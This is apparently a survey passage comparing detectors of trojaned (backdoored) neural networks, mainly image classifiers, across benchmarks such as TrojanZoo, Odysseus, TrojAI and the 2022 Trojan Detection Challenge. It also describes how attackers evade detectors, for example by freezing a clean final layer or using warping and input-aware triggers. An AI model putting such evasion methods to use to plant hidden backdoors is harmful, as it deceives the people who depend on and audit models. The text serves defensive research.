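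EX-RAY also tests four kinds of attack with large or variable triggers. One adds an ordinary object to the image, so that the model classifies a cat with a butterfly as a bird. Another adds a faint reflection, like one in a window. EX-RAY's accuracy on these attacks was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% to 70% for Neural Cleanse, ABS and K-Arm.

The paper also compares EX-RAY with MNTD on CIFAR10, using 20 clean and 20 trojaned models for each attack. MNTD classified 73% of the models correctly for the added-object attack and 58% for reflections, while EX-RAY with ABS reached 85% for both. The researchers chose these attacks for the size and variability of their triggers, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about class-specific triggers. EX-RAY's threat model includes attacks on a single victim class, and the defender needs only about ten clean images per class.

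### All-to-all attacks and why MNTD detected them

An all-to-all attack also forces the network to combine the trigger with what the image shows, because each class has its own wrong label. Xu and colleagues tested detectors against this attack, leaving out speech and film reviews because it seldom worked on them. The AUCs for the other tasks were:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR10 | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
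| Activation clustering | 100.0% | 77.4% | 90.9% |
| Neural Cleanse | 51.5% | 52.3% | Not applicable |
| Spectral signatures | 84.4% | ≤50% | 68.0% |
| STRIP | 62.6% | ≤50% | ≤50% |
| MNTD, one-class | 97.1% | 70.4% | 99.98% |
| MNTD, jumbo | 99.95% | 98.6% | 100.0% |

Neural Cleanse performed close to chance, as expected when no single label stands out. STRIP again has trouble because it blends images. If the trigger turns a 3 into a 4 and a 7 into an 8, a triggered 3 blended with a 7 contains evidence for both 4 and 8, so the network's prediction may be uncertain. STRIP's figures are also low partly because Xu and colleagues averaged its scores over whole training sets.

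Activation clustering has an advantage here that it lacks against confined trojans, because each class receives poisoned images from exactly one other class, and these may form a compact group. The method's perfect score on MNIST is consistent with the original experiments, which used the same attack.

The success of the main version of MNTD is more surprising, because every trojaned shadow model had a single target label. Xu and colleagues don't explain it directly, but the tuned queries' focus on small local patterns may be part of the reason. A network with an all-to-all trojan must also respond strongly to a small patch, and only the resulting label differs. The meta-classifier receives the outputs for all classes, so it could learn to detect the strong response without relying on which label results.

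The test changed the attacker's goal but still used triggers similar to those in MNTD's training. On CIFAR10 and the electricity data, they came from the same kind of random distribution as the small opaque triggers used in training, and on MNIST the trigger was a pattern of four pixels.

All-to-all trojans may be easier for MNTD to detect. On MNIST, the one-class version's AUC was 97.1% for all-to-all trojans and 61.6% for ordinary patch trojans. It also detected all-to-all trojans better than patch trojans on CIFAR10 and the electricity data. A network that learns a different wrong answer for every class may change more than one that learns a single target, which would make its outputs less like those of a clean model.

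A trojan confined to one source class probably has the opposite effect, since the network still behaves normally on most triggered images. None of the attacks that Xu and colleagues tested used cover samples. MNTD's high all-to-all scores are therefore weak evidence that it would detect a trojan confined to one source class, such as the one that lets an administrator pass for the chief executive.

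## Triggers that fill the image or change with it

An attacker can also make a trojan harder to find by changing the kind of trigger. Most stickers in the early experiments were small, opaque and identical in every image. Later triggers tint or bend the whole image, or differ from image to image, so they lack properties that several detectors rely on.

The number of pixels a trigger covers is a poor guide to how hard it is to detect. Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, tested a detector that picks out the pixels with the most influence on a prediction, copies them into other images and checks whether those images then get the same label. It caught 93.6% of images with a 3 × 3 patch and 74.3% of those with an 8 × 8 patch. It caught only 67.8% when the trigger was 9 to 16 separate pixels scattered over the image, although an 8 × 8 patch covers at least four times as many pixels. It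 also caught fewer images with a patch in the centre, where the patch overlaps the object, than with a patch at the bottom (68.1% against 93.0%).

Besides transparency, area also leaves out whether the trigger makes the same change to every image.

### Four kinds of trigger and the assumptions they break

Of these triggers, a large fixed pattern, such as a watermark or a cartoon over the whole picture, is the most similar to a sticker. Neural Cleanse can still represent it as a mask and a pattern, but the mask may be too large for the target label to stand out. STRIP can detect the pattern if it is strong enough to survive blending, as the Hello Kitty cartoon was in the original test.

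A colour or style filter, like those in a photo app, gives the picture a faded or warm look. Neural Cleanse can imitate some filters, but only with a large mask. Tinting every pixel of a 32 × 32 image 20% of the way towards orange needs a mask with a norm of about 205, slightly more than that of the 14 × 14 square at which Neural Cleanse reached its limit on traffic signs.

Other filters don't fit Neural Cleanse's formula. For example, a filter that raises contrast might change a pixel from 0.4 to 0.3 in one image and the same pixel from 0.6 to 0.7 in another, which increases the difference between them from 0.2 to 0.4. Neural Cleanse moves both pixels towards the same fixed colour, which multiplies the difference by 1 − m and so cannot increase it. Filters are also a problem for STRIP, because blending a filtered image with an unfiltered one weakens the filter's effect.

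A warping trigger slightly bends the whole image. The best-known example is WaNet, which *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes as an imperceptible warp with no pattern that repeats across poisoned images. Each pixel takes its new value from a nearby spot in the same picture, so an even patch of sky barely changes, while the edge of a sign shifts. Neural Cleanse therefore has no fixed pattern to recover. STRIP blends the image with a second picture, whose unbent edges may hide the slight displacement the network responds to.

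In an input-aware attack, a separate network computes a new pattern for each image. A pattern that works on one image may not work on another, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a single pattern that works on many. STRIP's blending may also break the match between the pattern and the image it was made for.

Universal Litmus Patterns and MNTD have a different problem, which is that their example models included no filter, warp or input-aware triggers. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, tested both detectors on WaNet, using 20 trojaned and 20 clean models for each. Litmus patterns caught only one trojaned model and flagged no clean ones. MNTD caught 16 trojaned models and wrongly flagged four clean ones.

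The two tests used different networks, so the gap may not come from the detectors alone. Still, MNTD's training triggers included faint full-image patterns, while litmus patterns learned only from small patches. But Kiourti and colleagues cite a study in which MNTD had a low AUC on "smooth" triggers, image-wide patterns that change gradually from pixel to pixel.

### STRIP on filters, scattered pixels and moving patches

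The most direct test of STRIP's assumption is the one in the MISA paper. Kiourti and colleagues trained 376 image classifiers with fixed triggers, including patches, noise, scattered pixels, photo filters and smooth patterns. They trained another 33 with varying triggers, for which they drew a patch at random from a set of shapes and placed it in one of nine positions. They set STRIP's boundary for a false rejection rate of 1%. Each cell below gives the share of triggered images caught, followed by the share of clean images wrongly flagged:

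| Dataset | STRIP, fixed | STRIP, varying | MISA, fixed | MISA, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 49.8% / 1.8% | 89.9% / 2.2% | 90.8% / 0.5% | 96.4% / 0.4% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 71.9% / 0.6% | 88.2% / 2.0% | 97.6% / 27.7% | 98.5% / 21.2% |
| CIFAR10 | 87.8% / 3.0% | 96.6% / 3.0% | 98.6% / 15.0% | 100% / 14.4% |
| GTSRB | 26.2% / 0.0% | 16.5% / 0.0% | 99.3% / 18.7% | 99.9% / 19.1% |

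STRIP's results on fixed triggers varied from model to model, with standard deviations of 24 to 37 percentage points. The averages mix patches with filters, so they don't show how STRIP did on filters alone. But the researchers found that the entropies of clean and triggered images could overlap heavily for filters, scattered pixels, varying triggers and patches near the main object. Some patches over the object even gave triggered images higher entropy than clean ones, the opposite of the pattern STRIP relies on.

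The overlap can't occur for all varying triggers, because STRIP detected them more often than the average fixed trigger on three of the four datasets. Each image still carried an ordinary patch, and STRIP had already worked on models with ten different triggers in its original tests. Papers often call both these triggers and WaNet "dynamic", but a moving patch is much more like a sticker than a warp.

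Kiourti and colleagues looked at individual blends to explain STRIP's misses. In one traffic-sign example, the trigger vanished because the other picture was white at the same spot. In another, the blend looked like neither of the original signs, and the network gave it a third label.

The choice of boundary may partly explain the poor result on GTSRB. STRIP flagged almost no clean images there instead of the intended 1%, so a higher boundary would probably have caught more triggered images. However, the researchers tried a range of boundaries, and none separated clean images from triggered ones well on GTSRB or MNIST.

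The MISA detector first computes an attribution map, which scores how much each pixel or internal feature contributed to a prediction. A one-class classifier trained on the maps of clean images then flags images with unusual maps. MISA inserts the highest-scoring features of a flagged image into 100 clean images with other labels, and reports a trojan if at least half of them switch to the label predicted for the flagged image.

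MISA needed internal features to detect triggers that cover the image. Using pixels alone, it caught 0.34% of images with a photo filter and none with a smooth pattern. With attributions from the network's internal layers, it caught 94.0% and 98.8%. A filter changes every pixel, so copying a small group of pixels to another image doesn't transfer the trigger, but copying a few internal features apparently can.

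However, MISA wrongly flagged between 14% and 28% of clean images on every dataset but MNIST, so the table overstates its advantage over STRIP, which had a much stricter boundary. MISA also requires white-box access and takes about 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction. Because it transplants features into images of other classes, it would probably miss a trigger that works only on images from one source class.

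### Large fixed patterns in a comparison of three older detectors

The MDTD study compares small and large triggers more cleanly, though all of its triggers were fixed patterns. Rajabi and colleagues tested STRIP, activation clustering and spectral signatures on six of them: a white square, a multicoloured square, a coffee mug, a circular watermark, a Hello Kitty cartoon blended over the whole image, and a pattern designed to be invisible.

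They changed STRIP's rule. Instead of measuring entropy, they blended each image with 20 clean ones and flagged it if the network returned the same label for at least ten blends. These are the results for three of the triggers, again with the share of triggered images caught followed by the share of clean images flagged:

| Dataset | Classes | White square | Hello Kitty | "Invisible" pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
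| CIFAR10 | 10 | 93.0% / 28.3% | 98.0% / 27.2% | 98.5% / 26.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 86.2% / 12.6% | 98.8% / 38.3% | 67.5% / 41.6% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 95.8% / 32.2% | 94.1% / 39.0% | 84.9% / 34.2% |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 95.8% / 8.2% | 99.4% / 9.1% | 99.5% / 9.8% |
| Flowers102 | 102 | 31.8% / 1.2% | 28.7% / 0.6% | 66.0% / 1.0% |

STRIP caught the full-image cartoon about as often as the white square, or more often, on every dataset. This supports the original claim that trigger area matters little, at least for patterns strong enough to survive blending. It also shows that STRIP can catch blended triggers, although one defeated it in a later CIFAR10 test.

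The dataset mattered more than the trigger, and the two datasets with about 100 classes had the fewest false alarms. With only ten classes, a clean image can easily keep the same label in ten of 20 blends, and a fixed rule doesn't adjust for this. A defender could instead use clean images to set the threshold for matching labels, much as the original STRIP sets its boundary.

Spectral signatures did little better than chance, catching 75% to 81% of triggered images and flagging 69% to 75% of clean ones. On four of the five datasets the two rates add up to almost exactly 150%, which suggests that the false positives are partly due to the number of images the method removes. It removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples, so if half the images carried a trigger, it would remove 75% of all images, and even a perfect ranking would remove half the clean ones.

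Activation clustering did no better. On CIFAR10, it caught every triggered image for five of the six triggers, but also flagged 77% to 89% of the clean images. For the sixth, the watermark, it caught 0.03% of triggered images and flagged 44% of clean ones. Both methods were designed to find a minority of poisoned samples in a training set, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the methods detect large triggers in that setting.

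### Searching among internal features instead of pixels

Trigger inversion can handle filters and warps if it no longer assumes the trigger is a small patch. Wang, Mei and colleagues propose FeatureRE, which looks for a pattern in the network's internal features. They observe that a filter may change every image differently but must still produce some common signal inside the network, because the network gives all the filtered images the same label.

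Suppose three filtered images produce these values for four features:

- (0.2, 5.1, 0.9, 3.0)
- (1.4, 5.0, 0.1, 2.9)
- (0.7, 4.9, 2.2, 3.1)

The first and third features depend on what each picture shows, while the second and fourth stay near 5 and 3. If the network also assigns the target label to clean images when those two features are set to 5 and 3, the two features probably carry the trojan. Points that share fixed values for some features lie on a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional version of a flat sheet. When the researchers plotted features from ResNets with six kinds of trojan, including a filter, WaNet and an input-aware attack, most triggered images lay close to such a hyperplane and clean ones did not.

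FeatureRE splits the network into a part A, which turns an image into features, and a part B, which turns features into a label. It trains a small image-editing network F to imitate the trigger, and at the same time searches for a mask m over the features. For a candidate label y, it minimises

L(B((1 − m) · a + m · t), y)

Here a is the feature vector of a clean image, t holds the average values of the masked features over the edited images, and L is high when the network gives y a low probability. The search has to meet three conditions:

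- the edited images F(x) must stay close to the originals;
- the masked features must vary little from one edited image to the next;
- the mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

The second condition largely replaces the mask size used in Neural Cleanse. FeatureRE still has a size limit, but it applies to features, so the trigger can change every pixel. It flags the model if the recovered feature values produce label y for more than 80% of images, without comparing labels with one another.

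To test it, the researchers trained 20 trojaned ResNet-18s on CIFAR10 for each attack and gave every detector ten clean images per class. They didn't run Neural Cleanse itself, but they did run four other detectors that reconstruct triggers. The table shows how many of the 20 trojaned models each one caught:

| Trigger | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
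| Filter | 13 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| WaNet | 11 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Input-aware | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 19 |

No detector wrongly flagged more than three of the 20 clean models. The four older methods were nearly perfect on patches but missed at least 80% of input-aware trojans. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) explains that TABOR fails because it penalises large and scattered patterns. According to Kiourti and colleagues, K-Arm can find photo filters only if the defender adapts its search to how such filters work, which requires guessing the trigger type beforehand.

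FeatureRE assumes that a trojan's features are independent of the rest of the image. An attacker who controlled the training and deliberately mixed the two reduced FeatureRE's accuracy from 98% to 65%, although the network's accuracy on clean images also fell by about seven points. The assumption is also doubtful for trojans confined to one source class, because the network's response to them depends on the trigger and the object together. Wang, Mei and colleagues don't report a test with cover samples, but FeatureRE caught nine of ten all-to-all trojans.

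Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, instead search each type of trigger separately. The defender lists general types, such as patches, blends, filters and warps, and the method tries random variations of each, keeping mostly those that push more images towards the target label. This needs only the model's outputs and a few clean images. They claim almost perfect detection, but the defender must have listed the right type of trigger, or one close to it.

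### A 2026 benchmark with ten attacks

FeatureRE did much worse in a recent, much larger test. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran it and Neural Cleanse on 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean models. On CIFAR10 and GTSRB, ten attacks each produced an equal share of the trojaned models. Six of these attacks, including WaNet and an input-aware attack, used triggers that transform the image. The trojaned MNIST models had only BadNets patches, and those for Tiny ImageNet came from seven of the ten attacks.

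| Dataset | Neural Cleanse, caught / false alarms | FeatureRE, caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% / 0% | 75.0% / 0% |
| CIFAR10 | 52.8% / 18.2% | 26.7% / 13.6% |
| GTSRB | 54.2% / 12.8% | 37.1% / 14.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 69.6% / 15.9% | 69.3% / 15.9% |

The paper gives no results for individual attacks, but states that Neural Cleanse did well on BadNets and failed on more complex triggers. On CIFAR10, Neural Cleanse caught 95 of 180 trojaned models. Only 72 of the 180 came from the four attacks with simpler triggers, so it must have caught at least 23 of the other 108. That minimum is about 21%, only slightly above the 18% of clean models it wrongly flagged.

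FeatureRE's low scores can't come only from unfamiliar attacks. It caught 48 of the 180 CIFAR10 models, but at the rates in its original test, it would have caught about 51 of the 54 models with BadNets, WaNet or input-aware trojans alone. It also missed a quarter of the plain patches on MNIST. The benchmark used several architectures, while the original test relied mainly on ResNet-18. This may explain part of the drop, but Yu and colleagues don't investigate it. They were promoting their own detector, although they tuned Neural Cleanse's threshold for each combination of network and dataset, which should have helped Neural Cleanse.

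DFBScanner examines only the weights and biases of the network's final layer, not the trigger. It is based on the argument that the network must turn the trigger into the target label there, whatever the trigger looks like, and that this usually leaves unusual values for that label. The best version detected 97.2% of the trojaned models and flagged 1.0% of the clean ones. However, it was configured using 160 clean models and 864 trojaned ones made with the same kinds of attack as those in the test.

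An attacker can avoid leaving such traces by taking the final layer from a clean model and keeping it fixed while training the trojan into the earlier layers. This reduced DFBScanner's detection rate to 11.7% on CIFAR10 and 2.5% on GTSRB. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by two to three percentage points and the attack's success rate by eight to nine points.

Attackers also keep producing triggers that evade the older detectors. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) uses natural features of an image, at varying intensities, as the trigger. In the paper's own tests, Neural Cleanse's anomaly index stayed below 2, and STRIP's entropies for clean and triggered images were similar.

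## Shared test sets and unseen architectures

The scores in these detectors' original papers don't give a fair ranking, because each group chose its own datasets, triggers and networks. On CIFAR10, Universal Litmus Patterns reached an AUC of 1.00 and MNTD reached 0.92 for patch triggers, but the tests used different networks and triggers, so the higher score doesn't show that litmus patterns are the better detector. STRIP's original scores are error rates for single images, so they can't be compared directly with either AUC.

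A shared test set lets researchers compare detectors on the same models, but whoever builds the set chooses the attacks, and that choice can decide which detector looks best.

### How the choice of attack changes the ranking

Pang and colleagues built TrojanZoo because researchers were testing attacks and defences under inconsistent settings. They ran STRIP and Neural Cleanse against the same eight attacks, with ten trojaned models per attack and 100 pairs of clean and triggered images per model. The table shows the share of triggered images that STRIP caught at a false positive rate of 5%. It also shows Neural Cleanse's average anomaly index for the target label, where a value above 2 counts as detection.

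| Attack | STRIP, share caught | Neural Cleanse, anomaly index |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 7% | 3.08 |
| Patch computed to activate chosen neurons | 13% | 2.69 |
| Reflection of another picture | 34% | 2.48 |
| Patch in a random position | 27% | 2.44 |
| Triggered images given the target class's internal features | 91% | 2.12 |
| Extra module added to the network | 10% | 0.04 |
| Triggered and clean images given similar internal features | 7% | 2.67 |
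| Trigger and model optimised together | 99% | 1.66 |

STRIP did best against the attack that optimises the trigger and the model together, which Neural Cleanse tends to miss. STRIP did worst against the plain fixed patch, where Neural Cleanse's index was highest. Neural Cleanse would therefore rank first on a test set with only fixed patches, and STRIP on one with only jointly optimised trojans.

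The architecture affects the attack as well as the detector. In Pang and colleagues' tests, most attacks succeeded more often on ResNets than on DenseNets, and least often on VGGs. Several detectors do worse when the trojan is less reliable, so a detector's low score on one architecture may be partly due to a less reliable trojan.

### Odysseus: 3,460 models with moving triggers

In 2020, Edraki and colleagues published Odysseus, a collection of 3,460 models, about half of them clean. It has more than 1,000 models each for MNIST, CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). The CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST models use four standard architectures (DenseNet, GoogleNet, VGG19 and ResNet18), and the MNIST models use four small convolutional networks.

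The trojaned models have 47 trigger patterns between them, most covering 1% to 3% of the image. The position of the trigger varies at random, so that a network can't simply memorise where it appears. There are three mappings from true labels to wrong ones:

- many-to-one, where every class goes to a single target;
- many-to-many, another name for an all-to-all attack;
- mixed, which combines the other two and leaves some triggered images with their true label.

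Edraki and colleagues also used the collection to promote their own detector. For a few clean images, it finds the small changes that would alter the network's predictions and combines them into one direction. It then shifts other clean images in that direction and flags the network if at least half of them get the wrong label. The idea is that a trojan creates a shared direction in which images of many classes are easy to misclassify.

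They compared this detector with four earlier ones on Odysseus, on early rounds of the TrojAI competition, and on the Tiny ImageNet networks from the original litmus-pattern experiments. The table gives the percentage of models classified correctly:

| Test set | Litmus patterns | MNTD | STRIP | Neural Cleanse | Their own detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odysseus, CIFAR10 | 68.6 | 92.5 white-box, 64.2 black-box | 67.3 | 66.8 | 98.7 |
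| CIFAR10, colour filters as triggers | 62.9 | 61.4 | – | – | 96.9 |
| CIFAR10, noise added in training | 60.9 | 71.9 | – | – | 84.6 |
| TrojAI round 0 | 62.5 | 65.1 | – | 65.0 | 85.0 |
| TrojAI round 1 | 56.9 | 57.5 | – | 57.7 | 83.4 |
| TrojAI round 2 | 54.0 | 49.0 | – | 57.1 | 73.0 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 53.4 | 46.6 | – | – | 61.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96.5 | 53.4 | 48.2 | 67.6 | 76.6 |

STRIP has no TrojAI scores because Edraki and colleagues had no triggered images for those rounds. Only the new detector has scores on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST parts of Odysseus, where it got 86.4% and 85.3%.

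MNTD's score of 92.5% comes from a white-box version, which Edraki and colleagues used to make the comparison with other methods fairer. MNTD's designers meant the defender to see only a suspect model's outputs, and in that setting it scored 64.2% on the same models. Edraki and colleagues don't state which version produced the scores on the other test sets.

The other three detectors had similar accuracies, but STRIP and Neural Cleanse missed more trojans and raised fewer false alarms than litmus patterns. STRIP caught 36% of the trojaned CIFAR10 models, Neural Cleanse 41% and litmus patterns 52%. If exactly half the models were clean, the published precision figures imply that STRIP wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean ones, Neural Cleanse 7% and litmus patterns 15%.

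### Whether architecture and position explain the failures

In Edraki and colleagues' view, litmus patterns transfer poorly between architectures. The 96.5% result on Tiny ImageNet is consistent with this, because all the networks in that test share one architecture. The limited transfer between VGGs and ResNets in the original litmus-pattern tests is also consistent with it.

But the two collections also differ in their mappings and triggers. The Tiny ImageNet networks each have one source class and one target class, while Odysseus has three mappings and moving triggers. Training and testing the patterns on one Odysseus architecture at a time would show how much the mixture of architectures matters, but the main paper reports no such test. In TrojAI's round 2, the number of classes also varies from 5 to 25, so the usual litmus-pattern classifier is a poor fit for that round regardless of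 architecture.

Odysseus also doesn't directly test unseen architectures. The researchers trained the detectors that learn from examples on 80% of the models and tested them on the rest, and they don't mention keeping any architecture out of the training set. The training set therefore probably included every architecture in the test set. The original MNTD experiments and a later retest did leave architectures out of training, but their results conflict.

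Edraki and colleagues' explanation is less convincing for STRIP. They argue that a trigger works regardless of the image only if its position is fixed, but a network trained on moving triggers can learn to respond to them anywhere, even in a blended image. On TrojanZoo, STRIP detected more of the randomly placed patches than of the fixed ones, and in the MISA experiments the pattern was the same on most datasets.

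The mappings are a more likely cause, since STRIP also did poorly on all-to-all trojans in the MNTD experiments. If the three mappings were equally common and STRIP caught only the many-to-one trojans, it would have caught about 33% of all trojaned models, close to the 36% it did catch. Neural Cleanse has the same weakness, and its rate of 41% isn't much higher. This is only an inference, because the main paper doesn't break down these detectors' results by mapping.

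Edraki and colleagues had a motive to show rival detectors failing, but their comparison includes a result on Tiny ImageNet where litmus patterns beat their own detector by about 20 percentage points.

### TrojAI: a contest with hidden models

TrojAI is a US government programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the intelligence services, and NIST operates the tests. In most rounds, contestants receive some models labelled clean or trojaned and use them to build a detector. They then submit the detector to a server, which runs it on models they can't see.

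The early rounds used image classifiers. Rounds 0 and 1 had five classes, and round 2 had between 5 and 25. Round 3 resembled round 2, but its networks also had adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. All four rounds used a single target class per trojan or close variants, so they don't test all-to-all attacks.

Pang and colleagues point out that TrojAI offers over 10,000 models, far more than TrojanZoo, but that contestants don't know which attacks produced them. This makes it hard to learn which attacks a detector misses. The attacks are also fixed, so the contest can't show what happens when an attacker adapts to a detector.

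Two research groups can report different scores for the same detector on the same rounds. On rounds 0 to 2, the DISTIL paper's scores for Neural Cleanse are 6 to 14 percentage points higher than those from Edraki and colleagues, perhaps because the groups used different settings or metrics.

### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that used trojans deliberately made harder to detect. The organisers added the trojans by fine-tuning clean networks, while penalising differences from clean networks and training each network to ignore patterns that were merely similar to its trigger.

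The main detection task had 3,000 networks, split equally into training, validation and test sets. They were small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, wide residual networks trained on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, and vision transformers trained on GTSRB. Half of the networks were trojaned. Half of the trojans used patches and half used faint patterns over the whole image. The rules barred contestants from training additional trojaned networks, because this would have favoured teams with more computing power.

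Two further tasks asked contestants to name a trojan's target label and to locate its trigger. The organisers used existing detectors as baselines for all three tasks, and for a final round with even harder trojans:

| Task | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ABS | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect trojaned networks, AUC | 73.7% | 63.4% | 62.9% | 99.98% |
| Name the target label, accuracy | 55.7% | 28.6% | 41.6% | 98.6% |
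| Locate the trigger, overlap with the true area | 6.6% | 5.5% | – | 28.4% |
| Final round, AUC | 60.3% | 49.8% | 49.0% | 100% |

Three of MNTD's designers co-wrote the competition paper, so MNTD's low scores there don't come from a rival group trying to make the method look bad.

In another part of the competition, contestants acted as attackers. They had to make 200 MNIST networks with trojans that worked on more than 97% of triggered images but that three test detectors, including MNTD, could not recognise. The score was the highest AUC that any of the three detectors achieved. It was 94.1% for ordinary trojans, 73.9% for the organisers' own harder ones and 49.3% for the winning entry.

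The scoring was flawed because contestants could improve their result by pushing a detector's AUC below 50%. A defender can turn an AUC of 30% into 70% by reversing the detector's verdicts. The best attacks still reduced MNTD to chance, even though the organisers had trained it on networks from the same submissions it was supposed to detect.

The final round used one of these attacks to make half of 1,000 new MNIST networks. All three existing detectors scored lower than in the main task, with MNTD and ABS no better than guessing. But two teams detected the trojans perfectly, and a third reached 99.7%.

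It is less clear how well the winning methods would work for someone who has downloaded a single model. In the main task, contestants had labelled networks with the same architectures and kinds of attack as the test networks. Most winning teams also used different methods for different datasets and architectures. The competition shows that trojans left detectable traces in those networks, but not that one detector can find such traces in an architecture it hasn't seen.

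### Classifying the weights directly

The team that won the main detection task calculated simple statistics for the weights in each layer and trained a classifier on them. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* tests an even more direct approach, which treats every weight as a separate feature. For a network with weights t₁, …, t_d, the probability that it is trojaned is

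p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁t₁ + … + a_d t_d + b))

Training on labelled networks sets the coefficients a₁, …, a_d and the constant b. A positive coefficient means that a larger weight in that position makes the network look more suspicious.

A network may have tens of millions of weights, far more than a classifier can learn to use from a few dozen examples. The method therefore checks how well each weight alone separates clean networks from trojaned ones, and keeps the best 1,000. The standard version first picks the 25 groups of weights that are most informative as a whole, so that one huge layer doesn't dominate the selection.

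This design requires the labelled networks to have the same architecture as the suspect one. The coefficient for a given position in a ResNet has no meaning in a vision transformer, which has different layers and a different number of weights. The method can tolerate a few differences, such as final layers of different sizes, by ignoring those layers. For a new architecture, the defender has to collect more labelled networks and train another classifier.

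Many models start from a public pre-trained network. Subtracting that network's weights leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning. Subtraction alone doesn't affect what a linear classifier can separate, because it shifts every network by the same amount. But if the defender then rescales the results, the scale depends on the size of those changes instead of the size of the original weights. Without this subtraction, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 on TrojAI's round 15.

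The standard version did well on most of the later TrojAI rounds:

| Round | Task | Architectures | Training models | Linear classifier, AUC | Best rival, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 2 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 3 | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 3 | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 2 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 3 | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
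| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 2 | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The linear classifier used the same procedure in every round, whereas the paper says that its rivals were generally tailored to each one.

Round 13 is the exception, because its training and test models had different triggers and came from different distributions. The linear classifier did no better than chance, and the only entry with an AUC above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion. This round is closer to a real defender's position than the others are, since an attacker has no reason to use the same triggers as the defender's examples.

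The method can sometimes detect Trojans whose trigger it wasn't trained on. In a test on Fashion-MNIST, the researchers trained it on networks with a watermark trigger and tested it on networks with a checkerboard trigger, then did the reverse. The AUCs were between 0.83 and 1.00. But these networks had started from random weights, so the method had to sort the weights within each layer first. Without sorting, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.63.

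Sorting has a cost when the networks share a pre-trained starting point, because it discards the positions of the weights. These AUCs compare networks from the 2022 challenge, which started from random weights, with fine-tuned networks from TrojAI's round 11:

| Networks | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge, MNIST convolutional networks | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge, CIFAR10 residual networks | 0.71 | 1.00 |
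| 2022 challenge, CIFAR100 residual networks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, GTSRB vision transformers | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNets | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNets | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformers | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting may hurt performance less than the last two rows suggest, since the sorted version still reached 0.99 on the official leaderboard for round 11. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

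The method generally needs about 50 labelled models per architecture, although 20 were enough for the small Fashion-MNIST networks.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) names redundant defences as a critical lesson of the programme. Round 13 supports this, since trigger inversion worked when weight classification failed. In its later stages, the programme moved from detecting trojans towards reducing the harm they do (mitigation). The report concludes that detection and mitigation both remain difficult and need further research.

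### Reading only the final layer

DFBScanner, the 2026 detector from Yu and colleagues, also reads weights but looks only at the final layer. For each class i, this layer calculates the score

zᵢ = wᵢ · f + bᵢ

where f is the list of features from the earlier layers, wᵢ holds the weights for the class and bᵢ is its bias, a constant added to the score. A trojaned network can raise the target class's score by increasing many of that class's weights, changing a few of them or raising the bias.

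Yu and colleagues found that how well a detector works depends on both the attack and the architecture. An earlier detector, which they call DQ, looks only for a class with an unusually high average weight. In a test with patches of various shapes, sizes and colours, DQ caught all 72 trojaned GoogleNets but none of the 72 trojaned PreactResNet-18s. DFBScanner, which combines up to 62 measurements of the weights and biases, caught all 72 GoogleNets and 68 of the PreactResNet-18s.

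It turns these measurements into one score per class and flags the model if the pattern of scores differs too much from the average pattern for clean models. This takes about a millisecond, and the defender needs no images.

The full benchmark has 5,124 trojaned models and 382 clean ones, covering 12 architectures. On its main part, DFBScanner detected 97.2% of 4,320 trojaned models and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean ones. The lower false positive rate in the paper's abstract, 0.95%, comes from a smaller test with 210 clean models.

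The smaller test also included the older detectors. DF-TND, which was almost perfect in its designers' small experiment, caught 22.4% of 1,200 trojaned models and flagged 10.5% of the clean ones. For Neural Cleanse, the paper reports an overall detection rate of 45.3%, but its results for the four datasets work out at about 58%. Neural Cleanse still did much worse than DFBScanner, but the published total makes the gap look larger than it was.

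In a separate test, DFBScanner also detected all 120 all-to-all trojans, because it compares the whole pattern of scores and doesn't need one class to stand out.

Its results varied more across architectures. On CIFAR10, it caught at least 96% of the trojaned models for four of the six architectures, but 80% of the VGG16s and 66% of the small six-layer convolutional networks. Yu and colleagues suggest that these two architectures spread the trojan's effect over several fully connected layers, leaving less of it in the last one. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes instead of ten, it caught 96.5% of the trojaned VGG16s and 98.6% of the small convolutional networks.

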